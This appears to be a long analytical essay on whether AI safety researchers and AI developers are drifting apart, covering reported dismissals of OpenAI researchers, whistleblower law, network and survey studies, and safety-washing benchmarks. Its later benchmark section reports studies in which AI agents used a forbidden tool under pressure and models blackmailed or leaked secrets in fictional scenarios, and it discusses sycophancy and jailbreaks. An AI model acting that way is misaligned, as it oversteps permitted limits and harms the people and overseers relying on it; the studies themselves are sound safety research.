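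The case for retaliation is circumstantial. CNBC found that all three had posted on X in September, calling for slower development or drawing attention to safety problems. But 394 employees had signed the petition on pacing, so support for it can hardly explain why OpenAI picked these three. A research leader at OpenAI also praised their work in an internal memo and agreed with their recommendations. Their unusually close contact with outside safety groups explains the choice better, and it is compatible with both accounts. OpenAI might have found real breaches of its rules, or it might have started treating conduct it had previously tolerated as a breach.

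In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two others, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is hardly neutral, and a promise to share information through agreed channels does not permit every employee to share it privately. His argument is stronger as a criticism of OpenAI's vagueness, because the dismissals would be easier to judge if the company had told its staff the exact limits of the agreed channels.

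On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They gave him until 13 November to answer. They also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

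The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. In mid-November, however, OpenAI named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. The fear of narrower access looks better founded, since by December Apollo Research was complaining about the limits on its access. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused these restrictions, which OpenAI might have wanted anyway.

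### Why people in the middle are useful and exposed

An outside evaluator new to a developer doesn't know which database holds the relevant records or what an internal name means. METR's investigators misread "PHASEONE" until their third visit to OpenAI. An employee who understands both the systems and the evaluators' questions can save them weeks. They can also explain to colleagues why the evaluators want a document, and tell the evaluators when a request is unreasonable.

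The same employee has to decide many times a day what to pass on. A written policy can list documents that can't be shared, but it can't easily cover questions that come up in conversation, such as whether a strange result is typical of a new model. The employee may waste the evaluator's time by saying too little or reveal how the model works by saying too much. The rules were also changing during the Hugging Face investigation. If managers later decide that the company shared too much, the employee who spoke to the evaluator is the obvious person to blame.

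Trust between friends makes this work faster but harder to defend. People who know each other from earlier jobs tend to use private messages, which leave fewer official records and can look secretive to an employer even when they contain nothing improper. Korbak and colleagues write that close communication was essential for building trust with the investigators. That communication could also have looked like a leak to OpenAI's security staff.

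In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's list of approved contacts for Apollo partly does this, because employees on the list can talk without fear of breaking a rule, but it gives everyone else a reason to stay silent. A rule that protected any employee who answered an assessor's questions truthfully, and made the assessor responsible for keeping trade secrets out of the report, would be safer for both.

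### What whistleblower law protects

*A Right to Warn* argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the dangers of AI don't involve any. California's SB 53 partly fixes this for employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

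The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but doesn't have to be right. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This requirement matters in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where an employer may have both a genuine complaint and a bad motive.

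But the law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to METR, Redwood Research or journalists. Korbak's messages to METR would probably not be protected, even if they had described a catastrophic danger. Balesni's conversations with executives might be, but only if he had warned them of such a danger and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. Wang's account concerns access to an inbox, so the law would help her only if she had also made a protected report.

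Other laws fill some of the gaps. The Illinois Act also forbids developers to punish whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act extends general EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules can protect someone who goes public if official channels fail or the danger is imminent, but it is less clear how far they would help an employee in San Francisco. Because Anthropic has sold shares to the public, US securities law should also protect staff who report that the company has misled investors, which could include making false statements about safety.

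In May 2025 the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect employees who report AI security flaws or serious dangers to the government or within their company. The bill might not cover an employee who talks to a nonprofit evaluator. The 2024 signatories had asked for a channel to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR already partly fills that role, but an employee who goes to METR without permission still depends on the employer's goodwill. That is why Casar and the other lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

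## Are safety researchers and developers becoming separate communities?

The dismissals at OpenAI gave employees a reason to hesitate before messaging a friend at METR. If enough of them hesitate, outside safety researchers and developers' staff could drift apart. Data would then show the two groups writing fewer papers together, moving less often between each other's organisations, publishing in different places, disagreeing more about how dangerous AI is, and supporting opposite sides in politics.

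The data needed to track most of these signs don't exist. There seems to be no published yearly count of papers that outside safety researchers write with developers' staff, or of people who move between the two groups. The available studies measure related things, and most describe a gap at a single point in time, so they can't show whether it is growing.

### Joint papers, job moves and venues

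The closest measure of collaboration between safety researchers and developers covers joint work between universities and companies of all kinds. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to identify the authors' employers. They compared the share of papers that had both academic and company authors with the share expected if authors teamed up at random.

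Suppose four in five authors work at universities and the rest at companies. If teams formed at random, the chance that a five-author paper had only academic authors would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that it had only company authors would be close to zero. About 67% of papers would therefore be mixed. If only 20% of real papers were mixed, the index would be 0.20 divided by 0.67, or about 0.3.

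The real index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37. It rose to between 0.33 and 0.47 when Maganur and Kejriwal estimated the affiliations of papers they had been unable to classify. On the corrected figures, mixed papers made up about 27% of the total in 2021 and 28% in 2025, so the divide looks stable, although they describe a "deepening institutional divide". A value below 1 is also unsurprising, since people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own workplace. Because the study covers every branch of AI, it would not reveal a change in the few papers that safety nonprofits write with Anthropic or OpenAI.

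Developers also do a good deal of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on safety and reliability from a selection of universities and companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The universities produced 438, or 14% of their research on generative AI, and the companies produced 255, or 20% of theirs. The count divides each joint paper among its institutions, so it doesn't show how many papers were joint.

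The only evidence on job moves comes from individual cases, such as Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had each come to OpenAI from another developer or a safety organisation. People were clearly still moving between the two groups in the mid-2020s, but three people whom OpenAI later dismissed are not a representative sample. A proper count would also have to account for the number of jobs on each side, because developers have grown so fast that moves towards them would have increased even if nobody's preferences had changed.

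There is little separation between safety researchers and developers in where they publish. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety. Safety researchers publish at general machine learning conferences, as developers do, or post their work online.

### How a network study measures division

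In a network study of a research field, each author is usually a dot, and a line, or tie, connects any two authors who have written a paper together. Researchers then sort the authors into groups and count how many ties connect authors in the same group.

A count of ties within groups means little unless we know how many would occur by chance. If ties form at random and one group makes up a share p of the network, the expected share of in-group ties is p² + (1 − p)². That is 50% for two groups of equal size and 82% when one group makes up 90% of the network, so a study could find that about four in five ties are within groups even when the groups mix freely.

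*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that 83.1% of ties were within AI safety or within AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. It did not compare safety researchers with developers, so the figure can't show how far apart those two groups are. The study is still the best example of using ties to measure division between communities.

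Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, in nearly equal numbers. Their network contained the 4,564 authors who had at least two of these papers. Because the two groups were similar in size, random mixing would make about half of all ties run between safety and ethics. The actual share was roughly a third of that.

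However, 51% of the authors in the network belonged to neither group, because their papers used keywords from both fields. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent with each other if the calculation covered only two groups, which would mean it either left out these mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. Leaving them out would make the division look larger than it is, since these authors are the most likely to link the two fields.

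Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the links between the two fields depend on a few people. For each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, they found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting them. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. When the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the whole network's reliance on a few prolific authors, not from a rift between safety and ethics.

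The distance between the fields is also modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could do so, which means ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the same two fields, using an AI model to score how much each of 3,555 papers engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, a category that includes any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on the inner workings of a language model, for example, may have no reason to discuss fairness in hiring. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, while 59 seriously tried to connect the fields.

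A comparable study of safety researchers and developers would have to classify people by employer as well as by subject. Roytburg and Miller classified authors only by subject. Under their method, a paper on deceptive models by an Anthropic employee and a Berkeley academic would count as a tie within safety research, even though it is the kind of cooperation the new study would need to detect.

A study of co-authorship would need to distinguish at least three groups: outside safety researchers, developers' safety staff, and developers' other staff. The most informative result would be whether safety staff work more with outsiders or with the colleagues who build the models, and whether that changes from year to year. The study would also have to include preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. Developers' technical reports would need special treatment, because a single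 report with 300 authors creates 44,850 ties between co-authors, nearly all within one company. The study would still miss work that developers never publish.

### What AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk

Several surveys have asked AI researchers about the dangers of AI, but none has compared developers' staff with outside safety researchers. The research group AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take the 2023 survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) present two other surveys. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is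 an interview study.

| Study | Date of fieldwork | Whom it approached | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Authors at major AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | About 14% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Field | Before February 2025 | Mostly conference authors, plus students and safety fellows | 111 | About 10% |
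| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Researchers at developers, universities and elsewhere | 25 | About 14% |

Most people invited to take these surveys did not reply, and those who did may have unusually strong views. The surveys are also old for such a fast-moving subject, and all of them predate the attack on Hugging Face.

AI Impacts asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version, so a minority must have given very high numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions took the existential threat for granted.

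O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. They see these results as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks receive. But the two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

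Severin Field's survey comes closest to finding two communities. Respondents who thought others overstate catastrophic risk also tended to think future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that we can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. Other respondents expected advanced AIs to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field describes the first group as seeing AI as a "controllable tool" and the second as seeing it as an "uncontrollable agent".

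Correlated answers don't prove that respondents form two separate groups. Height and weight are also correlated, but people don't divide into two distinct sizes. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, so many respondents must have held a mixture of both views. The two opposing worldviews also share a lot of common ground, since 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

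On average, safety researchers gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated a score of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Academics were therefore much closer to industry than to safety researchers. But the sample included at most ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and "industry" covered any company that employs AI engineers.

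Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek things like power and its own survival, or knew only the name. Those more familiar with it were somewhat more worried, but that could equally be because worried people read more about safety. Giving respondents a short text about the risks barely changed their answers.

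In interviews by Field and colleagues, the views of staff at AI developers were closer to those of the typical safety researcher than academics' views were. Twenty of the 25 participants put the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal recommendations and contacts made in a safety research programme, so the sample probably leans towards people who already take the subject seriously. Still, the interviews give some reason not to assume that people who build AI think it is safe.

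### How a split could happen

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, explain why it matters whether people's differences line up, a process political scientists call sorting. The more sorted a community is, the more you can infer from where someone works about their friends, their politics and their view of the dangers, and the easier it becomes to treat the other group as a stereotype.

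Bristow and colleagues wrote about the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, which they consider a false binary, but their reasoning also applies to safety researchers and developers. People who belong partly to both sides can act as "surprising validators". It is hard to dismiss an OpenAI engineer as an enemy of the company for saying that outside evaluators need more access, or an evaluator as a company spokesman for defending a redaction. Such people also make it likely that any majority includes some friends of the minority, who will object if the majority treats it badly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who belonged partly to both sides.

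People's choice of employer can separate them by opinion without changing anyone's mind. Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is unlikely to apply to a company that is trying to build it, and employees who come to think so tend to leave. The average views of people inside and outside these companies then move apart. Friendships divide along the same lines, because people befriend those they work with. But some people who leave one developer start another, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

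Money both separates and connects safety researchers and developers. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, its employees have been able to check daily how much the company's growth is worth to them, while outside researchers have no such stake. Evaluators and developers also avoid some financial ties to keep evaluators independent. METR turns down donations from developers' employees, and Anthropic says that evaluators should not own its shares. A network study would record this as separation, although it makes METR's reports more credible. But some funding for outside safety research comes from people who invested in Anthropic.

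Secrecy may divide researchers and developers more than money does, because it gives them different evidence. METR, which saw unreleased results, concluded that Anthropic's progress had sped up far more than Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected. Such gaps could become common if developers keep models that can do AI research to themselves, because outsiders and insiders would then be arguing about systems that only the insiders had used. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected developers to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

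Political campaigns can sort people fastest, because they turn shades of opinion into a yes or a no.

### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, then claimed in a short essay on the forum LessWrong, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), that people in AI safety had increasingly split into two camps.

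According to Tegmark, one camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, and safely, while the other thinks nobody should race to build it. He says the first camp tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for medicines. The leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, as did people from both camps. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading American developers, but none signed it.

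Tegmark did not claim that the camps match employers exactly. He wrote that someone at a top company had told him they would sign the statement if they weren't afraid of the effect on their career. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that he disagreed with the statement but that colleagues should feel free to sign it. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody at the company had suffered for supporting an earlier Californian safety bill. Others answered that no one could promise what would happen in future. The dismissals a year later made that doubt look more reasonable, although OpenAI denies that they were related to speaking out.

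Many of the replies objected to the essay itself. A commenter called Raemon agreed that the disagreement was real and important, but thought that asking people which side they were on would help create the sides. Another feared that AI safety would become like climate change in the United States, where opinions became part of people's identities and evidence stopped mattering. Someone else doubted this comparison because it relied so heavily on American politics.

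Several people said they fitted neither camp. One wanted governments to coordinate on a slowdown, but did not think a fairly responsible developer should stop by itself while others carried on. Another divided their time between promoting a halt and doing research that would help if no halt came. The commenter TsviBT dismissed this middle position as "fake" and argued that people should admit to themselves that there are two camps.

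Tegmark's defenders are right that the shared label "AI safety" can hide how deeply a developer that intends to build superintelligence and a campaigner who wants to prevent it disagree. But his main evidence is a statement that people could either sign or not sign, which would produce two groups however people's views were distributed. The division he describes is also about policy. Safety researchers disagree with each other about it, and would still disagree if they all worked for the same employer.

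*Turning a Blind Eye* (2025), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, described a similar hardening divide between "accelerationists" and "safetyists" in American AI policy. It argued that each side was so preoccupied with the other's latest move, such as a new campaign fund or California's SB 53, that both missed much of what was happening in their own field.

### Lawsuits, bans and calls to slow down

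The political conflict grew much more intense in 2026. On 12 November, nonprofits including the consumer group Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

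The suit is weaker evidence of a split among researchers than it appears, because campaigning organisations brought it, and safety researchers disagree about whether to halt development. It could still widen the gap by giving a company's lawyers a reason to discourage the chief executive from making warnings that could appear in a court filing, and to check what the safety team publishes.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in *Reason*. It has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Many more people could support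 the narrower ban, including some who work for developers.

Casar also led the 20 Democrats who questioned Altman about the dismissed researchers. If safety came to look like a Democratic cause, party loyalty would become another difference between safety researchers and developers. This hasn't happened yet. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and a Republican White House got six companies to promise outside audits.

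Election spending has divided AI developers. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Judged by these donations, Anthropic is on the same side as many of its outside critics.

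There are also signs of convergence. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, asked the whole industry to slow down, which many outside researchers had wanted for years, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing. Amodei does not fit obviously into Tegmark's scheme, since he wants to slow the race but not leave it. Asking for a slower pace is easy, however, and METR found that autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders who notice this may trust the company less than if Amodei had said nothing.

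Documents that name a fault are more convincing evidence against a separation than general appeals are. The 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, written partly by developers' employees, asked developers to do specific things. Developers' employees also contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, which said that companies fail to use good existing safety methods because their incentives are weak. Such employees are what Bristow and colleagues call surprising validators, and they would be much harder to find if the two communities had already separated.

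## Should safety researchers work with developers or keep apart?

Scott Alexander's readers often asked him why people who believe unsafe AI could end the world don't treat AI companies as opponents. These people could campaign for strict regulation, or at least stop congratulating friends who take jobs making models more capable. In his 2022 answer, Alexander compared AI safety to a world where oil companies and environmental campaigners attend the same parties. He thought the case for treating AI companies as opponents was "pretty slim", because safety researchers would lose a lot and would mostly hurt the companies that listened to them.

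### Alexander's argument, four years later

Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that respond to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he thought, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. Using invented dates, he asked whether people would rather see OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that a long enough delay might still be worthwhile, since researchers could use the time to work out how to make the technology safe.

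He also listed what safety researchers got from the alliance. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Most other AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, and a campaign might make them as hostile to it as Texas oilmen are to environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or help to draft regulation.

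Some of this still holds. The three companies Alexander named are still among the leaders, and Anthropic's chief executive has publicly asked the industry to slow down. Their support for safety research is harder to judge. OpenAI has dissolved its best-known safety team and dismissed three safety researchers. But both OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators work in their offices, which no leading developer did in 2022.

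Alexander wrote as if safety researchers could decide together whether to cooperate with developers or fight them, which now looks doubtful. In November 2026, nonprofits sued five developers to stop them from building more advanced models. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors within days of the lawsuit. It had presumably planned the programme earlier, but it didn't cancel it, so a company can apparently distinguish campaigners from evaluators. An evaluator joining such a lawsuit would be a harder test.

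The law has changed most since 2022, when Alexander could only wonder whether governments might regulate AI. The European Union, California and Illinois have since done so. A law that covers every large developer in a market avoids his main objection because it doesn't single out the conscientious companies. It doesn't remove his worry about China, although Chinese developers that offer their models in the EU must follow its rules.

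### The case for working with developers

The simplest argument for cooperation is that outsiders can't install most safeguards in a closed model. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, adds that one careful developer can change what the others do. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview that the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, he describes three ways to do this. The company can invent safeguards so cheap that competitors copy them. It can attract staff by behaving responsibly, which pressures competitors to do the same. It can also use its access to powerful models to show the world what they can do.

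Karnofsky also rejects the idea that everyone in the industry wants to slow down but is afraid to do it alone. He thinks many competitors don't believe in the dangers or don't care, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he thinks progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the delay, but thinks the loss of safety work would outweigh it.

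Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders and has a large financial stake in the company, so he has an interest in this conclusion. Part of it is also weakened by the events of September 2026, when Amodei and hundreds of OpenAI employees called for a slower pace, which suggests they would slow down if others did too. But Karnofsky's argument holds if even a few determined, well-funded competitors would keep going, and nobody has shown that they would stop.

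Safety staff may also raise standards across the industry. The 80,000 Hours career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out the precautions the company would take as its models became more dangerous. Most leading developers now have similar policies. But outsiders deserve some of the credit, since the idea came from METR.

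### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, makes a candid argument for working at a developer despite his serious doubts about it. He spent almost seven years studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, then moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says that joining might be the best way for him to help, and that he wants to see firsthand the kind of company he had been writing about from a distance.

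He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do things that others can't. It can study the most advanced models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour in models, show competitors what good practice looks like, and support regulation with the authority of a company that would have to obey it. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that a fair comparison would also have to consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

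He doubts that the job itself will help much if, as may be the case, most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such a document. He also sees a double-digit percentage chance that the technology destroys humanity's future, and believes that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

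Carlsmith considers several objections to people like him joining Anthropic. The company already employs so many safety researchers that they may all come to think alike, and he accepts that he is adding to the problem. His presence may also lead people to trust Anthropic more than they should, which is partly why he published his disagreements with it. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

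One reader replied that the essay read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith could achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty. The challenge is fair because he mainly compares joining Anthropic with not joining it, and declines to discuss what else he might have done. He responds to people who want to restrain developers from outside that researchers will need to know how to make AI safe even if a pause succeeds, since the pause is meant to give them time to work that out. He adds that insiders can help bring about a pause, for example by sharing credible evidence of danger.

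### How safety work can speed up AI development

Andrew Critch, who had followed debates about the risks of AI for about fifteen years, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that advances in safety almost always shorten the time until very advanced AI, because companies immediately use the ability to make a model do what people want. Customers get a more useful product, and the company's engineers get better tools for building the next model.

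Critch goes further and argues that no technical advance is safe in itself. For example, a perfectly obedient model will also obey a user who asks it to help build a dangerous one. Whether obedience makes the world safer therefore depends on who gets the model and what they want from it. A researcher who wants to do good has to think about how companies, governments and individuals will use an idea, even when working in a field with "safety" in its name.

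David Krueger, an AI researcher, describes a related problem in his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy an AI system that ignores instructions. As the system becomes better aligned, it becomes more useful, and its developer has a huge incentive to deploy it even though nobody understands how it works or can fully trust it. The developer keeps the profit, while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe. Partial progress on alignment could therefore be more dangerous than none, at least for a while.

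In the best reply to Critch, a commenter accepted that an obedient AI could still destroy the world. But the commenter argued that if an AI is much more likely to do so because its designers failed to specify its goals properly than because it obeyed the wrong people, work on obedience would help on average, even if it also sped up development. Another commenter argued that technical work that strengthens safety culture, such as alarming demonstrations and tests for dangerous abilities, is generally very positive.

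Critch would probably accept much of this, since he doesn't claim that faster is always worse. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it showed the public what was coming. He also mentions the argument that a long delay could let computing power build up, so that AI would later advance more suddenly. His essay gives researchers a reason to work out who will use their results, but it doesn't show that they should avoid developers, because methods published by a university are just as available to a developer's product team as those invented in-house.

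### Safety-washing

Cooperation could also help developers look safer without being safer. Safety-washing means presenting work or partnerships as safety progress when they do little to reduce danger. It can happen without anyone lying, because many tests labeled "safety" mostly measure how capable a model is.

In *Safetywashing*, a study mainly from the Center for AI Safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this for dozens of models. For the 26 chat models, they applied a statistical method called principal component analysis to scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, to find the single scale along which the models differed most. This scale captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's position on it became its capability score. The researchers then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability.

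A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For comparison, ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at about 68% on average. On every test below, a higher score means a safer model.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
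| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to talk it out of its safety rules | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
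| WMDP biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety.

The choice of formula alone can produce this effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, but the score is the sum of two parts:

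Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, so the first part is zero for both. But the second part is 0.09 for the more accurate model and 0.24 for the other, so the more accurate model appears to be better calibrated. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part.

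Ren and colleagues suggest that safety-washing has three sources: people assume that anything a safety team publishes must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety research to win grants. Only the second comes from developers, so outside researchers who stay away from companies could still safety-wash their work.

A property that correlates highly with capability can still be valuable. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed. But safety researchers needn't spend their time on such a property, since developers will improve it anyway. The study acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is any good. A comparison across many models also can't show whether a particular method works, because that would require trying the same model with and without it.

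Later studies suggest that more capable models do not automatically behave more safely. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. More knowledgeable models were clearly better at completing ordinary tasks for customers, with a correlation of 0.60. But they behaved somewhat worse in fictional scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. That correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers included 40 models, though they could not tell whether the change was real. Among models with similar knowledge, safety also varied by developer.

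*PropensityBench* (2025) gave AI agents a task and two tools, a safe one that always failed and a forbidden one that worked. Under increasing pressure to finish, such as tighter deadlines, the agents used the forbidden tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and a model's capability had little to do with how often it did so. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 with stronger reasoning was more vulnerable than the base version on several safety measures. Greater capability can even make a model less safe by definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example that GPT-5 could help design a weapon but GPT-2 could not.

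These results support both sides. Critics of developers can argue that a company shouldn't get credit for safety just because its models have improved. But if equally capable models from different companies differ in safety, developers' choices probably make a difference, which is a reason for researchers to try to influence them.

A company can cite a partnership with safety researchers as evidence that it is responsible, just as it can cite a flattering test. Outside researchers can protect themselves by keeping the right to describe their working conditions, as Apollo did at OpenAI.

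### Money, loyalty and outside pressure

People who depend on a company may also criticise it less. The clearest discussion of this is in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where one reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares. The reader argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no.

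An Anthropic employee replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friendships, a secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge probably biased them far more. Others answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee may well be right about friendships, but that would make the problem worse, because a researcher can refuse shares much more easily than they can avoid becoming friends with colleagues.

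Carlsmith agreed the conflict of interest was real and said he would accept the shares for now. He mentioned the good he could do by giving money away, but also his own security, his freedom to choose later jobs, and perhaps having children. He would give up the shares if he later decided he should. Another participant thought shares might help inside the company, because an employee who calls for a costly precaution can say it will hurt them too.

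Outside evaluators have a milder version of this problem, since they need companies to invite them back.

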